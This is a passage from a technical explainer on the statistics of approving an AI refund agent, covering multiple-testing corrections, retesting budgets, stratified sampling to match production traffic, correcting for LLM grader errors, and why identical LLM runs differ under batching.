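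If category $k$ is bad, it has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that all twelve categories pass is also at most 5%. This holds whichever category is bad, and the tests don't have to be independent. Statisticians call this procedure an intersection-union test, and *Familial inference* (2022) credits it to Berger in 1982. The risk of passing an agent that has a bad category is often far below 5%. With two bad categories and independent tests, it is at most 0.05², or 0.25%, as *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021) points out.

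The cost falls on good agents, which now have twelve chances to fail. An agent with a 0.1% failure rate in every category passes each 299-case test 74% of the time, but it passes all twelve only 3% of the time. To have a 95% chance, it would have to make no more than about one mistake in 70,000 decisions. Allowing a few failures per category helps a lot:

| Failures allowed in each category | Cases per category | Cases in all | Chance that a 0.1% agent passes all twelve |
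|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 3,588 | 3% |
| 1 | 473 | 5,676 | 36% |
| 2 | 628 | 7,536 | 73% |
| 3 | 773 | 9,276 | 91% |
| 4 | 913 | 10,956 | 97% |

Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe the same problem at the music service Spotify. Before Spotify changes its product, it compares the new version with the old one on randomly selected users. Some of the measures are guardrails, which must not get worse by more than a set margin. If ten independent guardrails each have an 80% chance of passing when the change is harmless, all ten pass less than 11% of the time. Schultzberg and colleagues prove that the producer's risk needs correction here but the consumer's risk doesn't. To keep the producer's risk at 5% over twelve categories, the retailer should limit it to 5%/12, or 0.42%, in each test. For the 0.1% agent,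 the plan with four permitted failures meets that limit, but the plan with three doesn't.

An easier remedy is to make each test more lenient, which *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) mentions as a possibility. This is a bad idea for refunds because, if disputed deliveries are the only bad category and the other eleven are nearly perfect, the chance of a false approval is almost equal to the risk allowed in the disputed-deliveries test.

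### When categories go live one at a time

The retailer may prefer to let the agent handle each category as soon as it passes, and leave the rest to clerks. One lucky test result could then put the agent to work in a category where it fails too often. If the agent fails exactly 1% of the time in all twelve categories, there is a 46% chance that at least one passes its 299-case test.

Whether the retailer needs a correction depends on what it wants to promise. *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) argues that twelve separate claims about twelve categories need no correction, because each claim still has its own 5% risk. That is reasonable if each manager answers for only one category. But if the retailer tells its board that every category the agent handles meets the target, it is making a joint claim, which needs a correction.

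The same goes for publishing twelve upper bounds. If all twelve categories pass, the retailer can claim with 95% confidence that every rate is below 1%. It can't also claim with the same confidence that one category's rate is below 0.4% and another's is below 0.7%, because each of those bounds could be wrong separately.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted risk by the number of tests. The chance of at least one false pass is at most the sum of the separate chances, so twelve tests at 5%/12 keep the total at 5% or less. Each category then needs

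$$n\ge\frac{\ln(0.05/12)}{\ln(0.99)}=545.3,$$

or 546 clean cases, which makes 6,552 in all. The agent with a 0.1% failure rate passes each test 58% of the time, so on average it gets seven categories instead of nine. Spotify's basic rule combines both kinds of test. It requires at least one hoped-for improvement, and it requires every guardrail to hold. Only the hoped-for improvements need the Bonferroni correction.

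Holm's method gives the same protection and sometimes requires fewer cases. For each category, the retailer calculates the chance that an agent with a 1% failure rate would do at least as well as this one did, which is $0.99^n$ after $n$ clean cases. It compares the smallest of these values with 5%/12. If the value is no higher, that category passes and the retailer compares the next smallest with 5%/11, then 5%/10, and so on. It stops at the first value that is too high.

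To see why this is safe, suppose $m$ categories are truly bad. When the first of them passes, all $m$ are still waiting, so the limit is at most 5%/$m$. The $m$ chances of a false pass therefore add up to no more than 5%. (*Multiple testing* (2026) reaches the same result through a closed testing procedure, which tests combinations of categories.)

Holm's method is useful when cases in one category are scarce. Suppose eleven categories have 546 clean cases each, but disputed deliveries take so long to investigate that there are only 299. Disputed deliveries would not pass under Bonferroni. Under Holm's method, the other eleven categories pass first, so the ordinary 5% limit applies to disputed deliveries, and 299 clean cases are just enough to meet it.

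If every category has the same number of clean cases, though, the first comparison still requires 546, so Holm's method doesn't reduce the number of cases needed. The retailer could instead plan for samples of 546, 537, 528 and so on down to 299, for a total of 5,573 cases. But one failure in the largest sample would then stop all twelve categories from passing. Schultzberg and colleagues also note that the confidence intervals for Holm's method are complicated and sometimes have no finite limit, which is one reason they chose Bonferroni.

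### Borrowing strength from other categories

Partial pooling tries to reduce the number of cases by estimating each category's failure rate partly from the results in the others. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, present software for this from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In its simplest form, the number of failures $x_j$ among $n_j$ cases in category $j$ follows

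$$x_j\sim\text{Binomial}(n_j,p_j),\qquad \ln\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}\sim\text{Normal}(\mu,\sigma).$$

The first part is the usual binomial model. The second part assumes that the categories' failure rates, on a logarithmic scale, scatter around a common average $\mu$ with a spread of $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is close to zero, all categories have nearly the same rate and the model in effect pools their results. If $\sigma$ is large, each category's estimate depends on its own cases. For values of $\sigma$ in between, the estimates move towards the average, which statisticians call shrinkage.

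Luettgau and colleagues designed the method for tests with few results, including tests of agents. One of their examples uses GAIA, with 165 tasks and about ten attempts per task for each model and setting. On most tasks, a model either always succeeded or always failed, as Agent A does. They therefore extended their statistical model to give each task its own success rate.

Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, measured how much pooling can save. They ran four small language models on more than a dozen sets of questions and treated the results on each full set as the truth. Then they drew small samples 1,000 times and estimated the accuracy on each topic with the formula

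$$\text{estimate}=\frac{A}{A+V}\times\text{own result}+\frac{V}{A+V}\times\text{prediction from other topics}.$$

Here $V$ is the sampling variance of the topic's own result, and $A$ is how much the true accuracies vary around the predictions. On average, the squared error was 30% lower than with separate estimates, about the same improvement as using 1.4 times as many questions. The confidence intervals were 20% narrower.

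The same formula can hide a category with a high failure rate. Suppose eleven refund categories each have a measured failure rate of about 0.2% from 300 cases, and the agent gets 3 of 60 disputed deliveries wrong, or 5%. An agent with a 1% failure rate would make three or more mistakes in 60 cases only about 2% of the time. If the prediction is the average of the other categories, the formula gives the disputed deliveries' own result a weight of 13%, so the pooled estimate is about 0.8%, which appears to meet the target. With 30 failures in 600 cases, the weight rises to about 69% and the estimate to 3.5%. Pooling is therefore most likely to hide a high failure rate in the categories with the fewest cases, which are also where it saves the most work.

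A strong prior that categories differ little makes this worse. In one example, Luettgau and colleagues use a prior under which $\sigma$ is typically 0.1 or less, so that the odds of success in one domain differ by only about 10% from the average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning. The statistical model's estimates were still accurate for both, because 1,257 and 6,768 answers outweighed the prior. For the refund agent, the odds of failure on disputed deliveries are 26 times those in other categories, and 60 cases would be too few to outweigh such a prior. Luettgau and colleagues advise checking what a prior implies before using it, and the retailer would have to replace this one.

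They also write that a hierarchical model needs no correction for multiple comparisons because it estimates everything at once. This Bayesian claim depends on the model being right about how similar the categories are. The model doesn't limit the consumer's risk for a category unlike the rest. A 95% probability for each of the twelve categories also doesn't mean a 95% probability that all twelve meet the target, but the retailer can calculate that joint probability from the same model.

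Pooled intervals can also be accurate on average but wrong for a particular category. In most of Fogliato and colleagues' tests, the pooled intervals contained the true value at least 90% of the time, averaged over topics. A method that was always right about eleven refund categories and always wrong about disputed deliveries would still average 92%. Pooling is useful for forecasting total losses or deciding which category to sample next, but the retailer should approve each category using only that category's cases.

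### Trying again until the agent passes

An agent that fails exactly 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing a fresh 299-case test. If the retailer lets it try ten times, with new cases each time, its chance of passing at least once is 40%. Retesting creates the same problem as releasing categories one by one, because one lucky pass is enough. Retesting makes sense after the engineers have improved the agent, but a change that does nothing also gives the agent another chance to pass by luck.

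The retailer can set an error budget, which is the total risk it accepts over all attempts. With a limit of ten attempts and a budget of 5%, each test gets 0.5% and needs 528 clean cases. If the retailer doesn't want a limit, it can give the first attempt 2.5%, the second 1.25%, and keep halving, so the total never exceeds 5%. The first attempt needs 368 clean cases, the second 437 and the third 505, with about 69 more for each further attempt.

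Updates to an approved agent also use up part of the total allowed chance of a wrong approval. A retailer that releases a new version every month and wants at most a 5% chance of approving any bad version in a year needs each version to complete 546 cases without a failure, the same number as for twelve categories.

Fresh cases for every attempt are expensive, so the retailer may want to reuse one set of holdout cases that the engineers never see. This is safe if the engineers learn only that a version failed, and testing ends at the first pass. The holdout cases then can't influence how the engineers build the next version, because every result they receive before testing ends is "failed". The chances of a false pass still add up to at most the budget, and the same 528 cases can be used for all ten attempts.

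If the engineers also see the number of failures, they can keep every change that lowers it, including changes that help only on those cases. The drawback of secrecy is that they have to find the fault using their own development cases.

### The best of several candidates

Testing ten candidate agents once each carries the same risk as testing one agent ten times. If every candidate fails exactly 1% of the time, the retailer has a 40% risk of approving at least one of them.

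Choosing the agent with the lowest measured failure rate also tends to understate that agent's true rate. If ten agents with a true rate of 1% each run on their own 500 cases, the lowest of the ten measured rates will average 0.38%. The chosen agent was mostly lucky, and a new test will probably show a higher rate.

The retailer can avoid both problems by separating selection from approval. It compares the candidates on one set of cases, picks a winner by any method it likes, and tests only the winner on 299 new cases. The consumer's risk stays at 5% however many candidates there were, because the new cases played no part in the choice. Testing all ten candidates and correcting for the number of tests would instead take 528 cases for each. If the winner fails and the retailer tests the runner-up, that counts as a second attempt.

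### Fixed floors for financial agents

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, working draft, September 2026), a proposal for banks, uses the rule that every requirement has to pass. It suggests that each deployed agent should have a Profile, a document that states what the agent may do, under which conditions and controls, and what evidence supports the claim.

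The draft says an institution should set minimum requirements, called floors, before the runs. Good results on other measures can't make up for missing a floor. The draft also reports each measure separately instead of combining them into a single score. For an agent that reviews alerts about financial crime, one floor is that it never invents a fact in a report. An agent that invents one gets no Profile, however many alerts it sorts correctly.

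By the intersection-union argument, adding floors doesn't raise the risk of issuing a Profile to a bad agent. However, the draft gives no sample sizes and lists the number of repeated runs among its open questions. Without a required minimum, 30 clean runs satisfy a floor as well as 3,000 do, although 30 allow a failure rate of almost 10% and 3,000 allow only 0.1%.

Profiles also expire. In the draft's two worked examples, a Profile lasts one month, or until the model, the tools or the controls change materially. If each renewal required passing a 299-case test with no failures, an agent with a 0.1% failure rate would have only a 3% chance of keeping its Profile through twelve renewals. Retesting after every failure would give good agents more chances to pass, but it would do the same for bad ones. A reader would need to know the number of earlier attempts to judge a pass, but the draft's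 list of minimum contents for a Profile doesn't include it.

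## Making the test sample match production use

The bounds in the earlier sections apply to production only if the test cases are a random sample of the requests the agent will receive there. Hand-built test suites are rarely random samples. Their writers tend to include far more unusual requests than customers send, because those seem most worth testing. The failure rate on such a suite can be more than ten times the rate in production.

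### The operational profile

An operational profile is a list of the request types a system receives, with the probability of each. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, presented a systematic way to draw one up and use it to guide development and testing. His later StickyMinds article, *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, gives the example of a call-forwarding service, where 85 of the 500 test cases went to incoming faxes because they made up 17% of use.

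Musa reports that AT&T applied his wider method, which includes the profile, to two releases of a telephone switching system. Customers reported a tenth as many problems, and system testing took half as long. These are the inventor's own figures, and they don't show how much of the improvement came from the profile.

He also writes that finding the probabilities usually isn't difficult, because the business side of a company often has the data already. Shukla, Carrington and Strooper call the same task crucial and difficult, especially for software components. A retailer that already handles refunds can find the probabilities easily by counting last year's requests.

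Suppose the retailer's requests fall into three strata, which are groups that it samples and measures separately:

| Stratum | Share of requests | Failure rate | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine requests | 90% | 0.2% | 0.18 points |
| Exceptions to the usual rules | 9% | 2% | 0.18 points |
| Disputes | 1% | 15% | 0.15 points |

The production failure rate is the sum of the last column, 0.51%, which meets the 1% target. A suite with equal numbers of cases from each stratum would report (0.2% + 2% + 15%)/3, or 5.7%. The retailer would reject an agent that makes half as many mistakes as it allows. A suite of routine requests alone would report 0.2%. (The overall rate can still hide a stratum as bad as disputes are here, which is the reason for separate thresholds.)

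Bell Labs engineers ran into this problem before Musa's paper. *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990) describes a large system whose reliability in a user trial differed from what its developers had expected, and attributes the gap to differences in the operational profile.

### Weighting the results

The retailer can keep its suite of equal thirds if it weights the results. Write $W_h$ for the share of production requests in stratum $h$, and $\hat p_h$ for the failure rate measured on $n_h$ randomly drawn cases from that stratum. The stratified estimate and its variance are

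$$\hat p=\sum_h W_h\hat p_h,\qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat p)=\sum_h W_h^2\,\frac{p_h(1-p_h)}{n_h}.$$

The estimate is right on average however many cases each stratum gets, as long as none gets zero. The allocation affects only the precision. Proportional allocation gives each stratum its production share of the cases, as Musa did with the faxes. Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, gives the smallest variance for a fixed total. One more case in stratum $h$ lowers the variance by about $W_h^2p_h(1-p_h)/n_h^2$. At the best allocation this gain is the same in every stratum, since otherwise it would pay to move a case from one to another. That means

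$$n_h\propto W_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}.$$

For 1,000 cases the options compare as follows:

| Allocation | Routine | Exceptions | Disputes | Standard error | 95% upper bound if no case fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 900 | about 90 | about 10 | 0.225 points | 0.30% |
| Proportional | 900 | 90 | 10 | 0.220 points | 0.30% |
| Equal thirds, weighted | 334 | 333 | 333 | 0.232 points | 0.81% |
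| Neyman | 713 | 224 | 63 | 0.178 points | 0.38% |

Proportional allocation is barely better than simple random sampling, because most of the variance lies within the strata. Neyman allocation matches the precision of simple random sampling with 37% fewer cases. It gives disputes six times their share of production, but routine requests still get most of the cases.

Neyman's formula uses the failure rates the test is supposed to measure. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) notes the same difficulty in testing neural networks. The retailer can estimate the rates from a small pilot test, but a pilot of 100 routine requests has an 82% chance of finding no failures. The formula would then assign no further cases to routine requests, which make up 90% of the traffic. Adding one imaginary failure to each stratum's pilot results prevents this. Adaptive designs,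 such as one in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), instead update the allocation as results come in. If the retailer also wants to stop testing as soon as it has enough evidence, it needs an anytime-valid interval for the weighted rate.

### Strata without failures

Like the Wald interval, the variance formula treats a stratum with no observed failures as if its failure rate were known to be zero. If the Neyman sample finds no failures in 713 routine requests, four in 224 exceptions and nine in 63 disputes, the weighted estimate is 0.30%. Adding 1.645 standard errors gives an upper bound of 0.45%, which is below the true rate of 0.51%. The calculation leaves out the 0.18 points that routine requests contribute to the true rate. A sample of 713 routine requests has no failures 24% of the time.

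A safe method is to calculate a Clopper-Pearson bound for each stratum, allotting each a third of the 5% error probability, and then sum the bounds weighted by production share. Routine requests contribute 0.52 percentage points, exceptions 0.43 and disputes 0.26, for a total bound of 1.2%. This bound is valid but pessimistic, because it assumes all three strata are at their limits at once.

If no case fails in any stratum, there is a sharper bound:

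$$p_U\approx 3\max_h\frac{W_h}{n_h}.$$

The bound comes from the worst case, in which all the undetected failures lie in the stratum where each test case represents the most traffic. If the test cases are split equally among three strata, that stratum is routine requests, and 1,000 cases without a failure give a bound of 0.81% instead of the usual 0.30%.

Proportional allocation is the simplest choice for an approval test. The retailer can enter the total number of failures in the Clopper-Pearson formula as if the sample were simple random. This is safe because, for a given overall failure rate, differences between strata make a very low number of failures less likely.

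### Importance sampling

Importance sampling applies the same correction to individual requests. If a request has probability $P$ in production and the tester picks it with probability $Q$, its result gets a weight of $P/Q$. The estimated failure rate is

$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P_i}{Q_i}\,x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Survey statisticians know this as the Hansen-Hurwitz estimator, and *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* uses it to test language models on code. In the suite of equal thirds, a failed routine request counts as 2.7 failures and a failed dispute as 0.03.

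The retailer might use a risk score to pick requests that are likely to fail. If the score predicts failure reasonably well, this makes the estimate more precise, up to a point. The variance is smallest when $Q$ is proportional to $P$ times the square root of the failure probability, so if one request is four times as likely to fail as another, its ratio $Q/P$ should be only twice as large.

Oversampling difficult requests much more heavily gives the routine cases very large weights. Suppose only 2% of the retailer's 1,000 test cases are routine, with the rest split equally between exceptions and disputes. Each routine case then has a weight of 45. In 96% of such tests, none of the 20 routine cases fails, and the estimate is typically about 0.33%. Each routine failure adds 4.5 percentage points to the estimate. The estimates average 0.51%, but hardly any single test comes close to that. The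 measured spread is also small in a typical test, so the retailer has no sign that the estimate is unreliable.

One way to limit the weights is to draw half the cases at random from production and the other half by risk. Each request is then at least half as likely to be drawn as it is to occur in production, so no weight can exceed 2. Capping the weights after the test also makes the estimate less variable, but it makes the failure rate look too low because it reduces the weights of the failures that count most.

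### Finding failures and estimating their rate

A test that finds many failures is useful to engineers, but it may be a poor measure of the failure rate. In *Evaluating More with Less*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026) compared fourteen ways of picking a subset of tasks on ten public agent tests. They used the published results of 12 to 101 agents per test, so they knew each agent's score on the full set of tasks.

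On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, they allowed each method to pick 100. One method asked a language model to rate every task on five kinds of difficulty, such as how hard the fault is to locate, and picked the tasks with the highest totals. Another, Category Partition, grouped tasks by features such as length and took one from each group in turn. These are the medians over 13 agents:

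| Way of picking 100 tasks | Failures found | Error in the success rate | Cost of the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 27.4 | 3.3 points | $45 |
| Category Partition | 29.0 | 1.8 points | $47 |
| Judged difficulty | 53.0 | 25.8 points | $80 |

Picking the difficult tasks nearly doubled the number of failures found, but it also made the agents look far worse than they were. Across all ten tests, random sampling estimated the success rate significantly better than each of the six difficulty-based methods.

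Weighting can't correct that estimate because the method always picks the same 100 tasks. The other 400 have no chance of selection, so the weight formula would divide by zero. If the method instead drew tasks at random, with higher probabilities for harder ones, and recorded those probabilities, it could find extra failures and still support an unbiased estimate.

Category Partition doesn't have known selection probabilities either. It did best on five of the ten tests, but on a set of programming-competition problems its median error was 13.8 points, compared with 4.2 for random sampling. It takes tasks from each group in turn, so small groups count as much as large ones, much like in the suite of equal thirds. For neural networks, *DeepSample* (2024) notes that selection methods not based on probability sampling don't guarantee unbiased estimates. Asgari and colleagues also studied agents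 that typically fail on 27% to 77% of tasks. An error of 1.8 points would be excellent for those agents, but it is larger than the retailer's whole target.

The retailer therefore needs two samples, one of difficult requests for its engineers and a separate random or properly weighted one for the approval decision. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) likewise distinguishes testing to detect as many errors as possible from testing to assess reliability.

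### Modelling the conditions of use

Three strata are easy to weight, but requests differ in many ways at once. If the retailer describes each request by five features with six possible values each, there are 7,776 combinations, too many to estimate separately. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) proposes building the profile from simpler parts. Its main example is a system that detects obstacles in front of trains.

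The tester first lists the conditions the system can encounter, such as types of track, signals and weather, then divides each into classes and states how common each class is. Where conditions depend on each other, as temperature depends on the season, the tester describes the link with a simple function. An algorithm then calculates a probability for every combination. The tester can use these probabilities to generate new test cases in realistic proportions or to reweight existing tests.

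To reweight old tests, the tester assigns each one to a class and weights it by the class's share in the model of production use divided by its share in the test set. Wiesbrock gives the example of an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94% accuracy. Another reverses the numbers and measures 86%. With the proportions of cats and dogs in Germany, the accuracy is 90.7%, and both testers would get that result on average if they weighted their tests.

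Wiesbrock warns that reweighting also changes the significance levels, so a bound calculated for the original test no longer applies. A class with no tests is a bigger problem because it has no result to weight. His method works best when all cases within a class are about equally likely to fail. He admits that testers can rarely achieve this systematically, but argues that any approximation of the population is better than none.

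That last claim is too strong. An unweighted test on 500 cats and 500 dogs would show an accuracy of 90%, which is close to the truth. A tester who believed that only one animal in ten is a dog would adjust this to 94%, which is further from the truth. For refunds, the retailer should take the profile from its records where it can and check how much the answer changes under other plausible profiles. *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013) recommends a similar approach to planning tests, because the best plan for one profile may do badly under another.

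### When the grader makes mistakes

A representative sample doesn't remove grading errors. Suppose the agent fails in 1% of runs. The grader, a language model, misses 20% of the failures and wrongly flags 1% of the correct decisions. The measured failure rate is

$$0.01\times0.80+0.99\times0.01=0.0179,$$

or about 1.8%. More than half of the flagged decisions are correct, because there are 99 correct decisions for every wrong one.

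If the retailer knows the grader's error rates, it can undo the distortion. Write $m$ for the measured rate, $a$ for the share of failures that the grader misses, and $b$ for the share of correct decisions that it flags. Then $m=p(1-a)+(1-p)b$, and solving for $p$ gives

$$\hat p=\frac{m-b}{1-a-b}=\frac{0.0179-0.01}{0.79}=0.01.$$

The formula comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models as graders. In practice the retailer has to estimate $a$ and $b$ by having people check $n_F$ failed and $n_S$ correct decisions, which adds uncertainty. The variance is approximately

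$$\frac{1}{(1-a-b)^2}\left[\frac{m(1-m)}{n}+\frac{p^2a(1-a)}{n_F}+\frac{(1-p)^2b(1-b)}{n_S}\right].$$

With 10,000 runs graded by the model, the standard error would be 0.17 points if $a$ and $b$ were known. If they are estimated from 100 failed and 1,000 correct decisions, it is 0.43 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.15% to 1.85%. Nearly all of the increase comes from uncertainty about $b$. If the grader flags 1.4% of correct decisions, not the estimated 1%, the corrected rate is too high by about half a point. The corrected rate would be negative if the grader flagged fewer than 1% of all runs.

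Those 1,100 human judgments would have been more useful without the model. A clerk who graded 1,100 randomly drawn decisions would get a standard error of 0.30 points. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected model grader beats people alone for the same number of human judgments. It helps most when about half the outputs are correct, but nearly all of the retailer's are. By their formula, the grader here would have to flag fewer than about 0.47% of correct decisions to be worth using, even if it cost nothing to run.

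They tested seven models as judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough to beat human grading alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier test. Their corrected 95% intervals on Chatbot Arena contained the true value at least 95% of the time but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide on average. Such intervals are adequate for comparing chatbots but far too wide to check a 1% target.

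### Combining model grades with human grades

Prediction-powered inference corrects the model's grades with a random sample of human grades, much as *CELEUS* corrects its guesses:

$$\hat p=\text{rate flagged by the model in all runs}+\text{average of (human}-\text{model) in the sample}.$$

Suppose the model flags 179 of 10,000 runs, and a clerk grades a separate 1,000. The model flags 18 of the clerk's runs, but only 10 are real failures. The correction is −0.8 percentage points, which lowers the estimated failure rate from 1.79% to 0.99%.

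With this grader, the standard error is 0.37 points, larger than the 0.31 points from the clerk's 1,000 grades alone. But the retailer can give the model's grades less weight by multiplying them by about 0.4 in both parts of the formula. The estimate is still right on average, and the standard error falls to 0.26 points. The clerk would have to grade about 470 more decisions to get the same precision without the model.

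This method needs human grades from the same population as the runs. Suppose the clerk's sample dates from November, when the agent failed 1% of the time, and the retailer applies the resulting correction of 0.79 points in January, when the agent fails 2% of the time. The model flags 2.58% of January's runs, so the corrected estimate is 1.8%. The Rogan-Gladen formula gives the correct 2%, because its correction depends only on how often the model misjudges failures and how often it misjudges correct decisions.

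Lee and colleagues recommend it for this reason, but they assume that those two error rates stay the same. A grader will probably misjudge disputes more often than routine requests, so a January with more disputes can change its error rates as well. The retailer should check the grader separately in each stratum.

### Simulated customers

Many refund requests turn into conversations, and a fixed test case doesn't include answers to whatever the agent asks. The retailer can have a second language model play the customer. This makes it easy to run thousands of conversations with the strata in exactly the right proportions, but the simulated customers within each stratum may still be unrealistic.

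Suppose the simulated customers in disputes always describe the problem clearly and supply the right documents. The agent might then fail in 5% of simulated disputes but 15% of real ones. The weighted estimate of the overall failure rate would be 0.41% instead of 0.51%, and more simulated conversations would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure. Weighting can't correct this if no simulated customer gets angry, contradicts himself or sends a photo of the wrong parcel.

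The simulator can also make the agent look less reliable than it is. If it invents an order number, the agent may correctly refuse a refund that the test case requires, and be marked as failing. Before relying on the simulator, the retailer should compare the agent's failure rates on simulated and real requests in the same stratum. A small comparison can detect only a large difference, so the approval test should still use real requests.

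### Changing traffic and new request types

At the example's failure rates, the agent stops meeting the 1% target once disputes replace enough routine requests to exceed about 4.3% of traffic. The retailer can watch for this with little effort, because it only has to sort requests into strata, not grade the decisions. Each week, it can then recalculate the overall failure rate from the old test results and each stratum's new share of traffic.

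The old results may no longer be precise enough, though, because the Neyman sample contained only 63 disputes. The uncertainty about their failure rate adds a standard error of 0.04 points to the overall rate when disputes are 1% of traffic, and 0.22 points when they are 5%. Reweighting also assumes that the failure rate within each stratum hasn't changed. If customers discover a new way to make false claims, the share of disputes may stay at 1% while the agent gets many more of them wrong. Detecting this requires grading new decisions from production.

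A new request type has no test results. If the retailer starts selling gift cards and refund requests for them make up 0.5% of traffic, the agent's overall failure rate could be anywhere from 0.51% to 1.01%, depending on how many of them fail. These requests alone could use up the whole margin below the target.

Rare types of request that already exist are also easy to miss. *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (National Academies, 1999) says that a description of the population must include the infrequent and exceptional as well as the common and typical. But a random sample of 1,000 requests has a 37% chance of containing no examples of a type that makes up 0.1% of traffic.

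The rule of three can limit how much traffic the list might be missing. If the retailer draws 3,000 fresh requests and all of them fit the types on its list, then with 95% confidence the missing types make up no more than about 0.1% of traffic. Even if the agent gets every request of the missing types wrong, they can add no more than that to the overall failure rate. The retailer can also tell the agent to pass any request that fits no known type to a clerk, but it then has to test how reliably the agent recognises such requests.

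## Why identical runs give different results

Even if the test sample matches production perfectly, the agent may grant a refund on one run and refuse the same request on the next. This within-task variation comes partly from the language model and the server that runs it, and partly from the systems and people the agent deals with.

### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes one token at a time. It calculates a score $z_i$ for every possible next token, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

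$$P_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

It then draws a token at random with these probabilities. $T$ is the temperature. Suppose the agent has reached the word that states its decision, and "approve" scores one point higher than "refuse". The agent approves 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5, and more than 99.99% at 0.1. At temperature zero, the software skips the draw and takes the token with the highest score.

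Fixing the seed, the number that starts the random number generator, also makes the draws repeatable. Either method would make two runs identical if the scores stayed the same, but the scores can change slightly from run to run.

### Rounding and server load

Computers round the result of every addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1230, 4 and 4. If it starts from the left, it gets 1234, which it rounds to 1230, and adding the second 4 gives 1230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1230 + 8 = 1238, which it rounds to 1240. Real computers usually keep more digits, but a model does billions of additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) adds the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different sums.

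Parallel processors can finish in an unpredictable order, but Horace He points out that a language model normally produces text without any operations whose results depend on that order. When he repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip, the result was identical every time. Many people blame the differences between runs on this ordering, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), which argues against deterministic inference, lists it among the causes because some libraries do use such operations.

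He traces the variation to the other users. A server processes several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel, a small program that runs on the chip, adding four numbers for each request. With one request in the batch, the kernel splits the work between two processors and calculates $(a+b)+(c+d)$. With four requests, both processors have enough to do without splitting the work, so each handles whole requests and calculates $((a+b)+c)+d$. The retailer's request can therefore get slightly different scores at noon and at midnight.

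Rounding differences usually don't matter, because one token scores far above the rest. When two tokens are almost tied, rounding can decide which one the model picks. That token then becomes part of the model's input, so every later token can change too.

He measured the effect by asking Qwen3-235B, an open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The 1,000 answers, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 different versions, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and eight gave it as "New York City". Most of the 80 versions must have diverged later, among the 992.

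He then switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add the numbers for a request in the same order regardless of batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

Qwen3-235B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can send a token to a different one, which changes the result much more than the rounding alone would. Batch-invariant kernels prevented this too, since the router always received the same numbers. They may not be enough on servers that limit how many tokens each expert can process, because other users' tokens can use up that limit.

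### What identical output costs

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they can't use the fastest order of calculation for each batch size. In a speed test by He, a smaller Qwen model took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with the standard software and 55 seconds with the batch-invariant kernels. A better kernel for one operation cut the 55 seconds to 42.

He hadn't put much effort into speed, but later systems can also lose a lot of it. Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant kernels cut a server's text output by up to 74%. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server on which a single request for deterministic output forces the whole batch onto the slower kernels, cutting throughput by 56%. It suggests that this slowdown may be why people mostly use deterministic inference for debugging and verification.

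Zhao and colleagues propose a faster method than batch-invariant kernels. Their system pads every batch to the same size with dummy entries, so the fast kernels always add numbers in the same order. It processes each new prompt on its own, since prompts vary too much in length to pad them all. One step of text generation took 32.6 milliseconds with this method, compared with 88.4 for batch-invariant kernels and 19.4 for the standard ones. The output is identical only if the hardware, the kernels, the number format and the division of work between chips stay the same.

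### What inference engines and providers offer

A retailer that runs an open model on its own servers can get identical output. vLLM, a widely used inference engine, has a setting that turns on batch-invariant kernels, described in the *Batch Invariance* page of its documentation. The setting is still in beta and off by default, but the developers have tested it on dozens of models, including mixture-of-experts models. SGLang, another engine, has had a deterministic mode since 2025, when LMSYS published *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*.

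The retailer should still check its own installation by running the same cases under light and heavy load. Yang, In and Zhang (2025), in *Batch-invariance*, tested vLLM's first version of the feature on several small models, and none of them was batch-invariant on their machines. They didn't test the model that the feature's developers had used.

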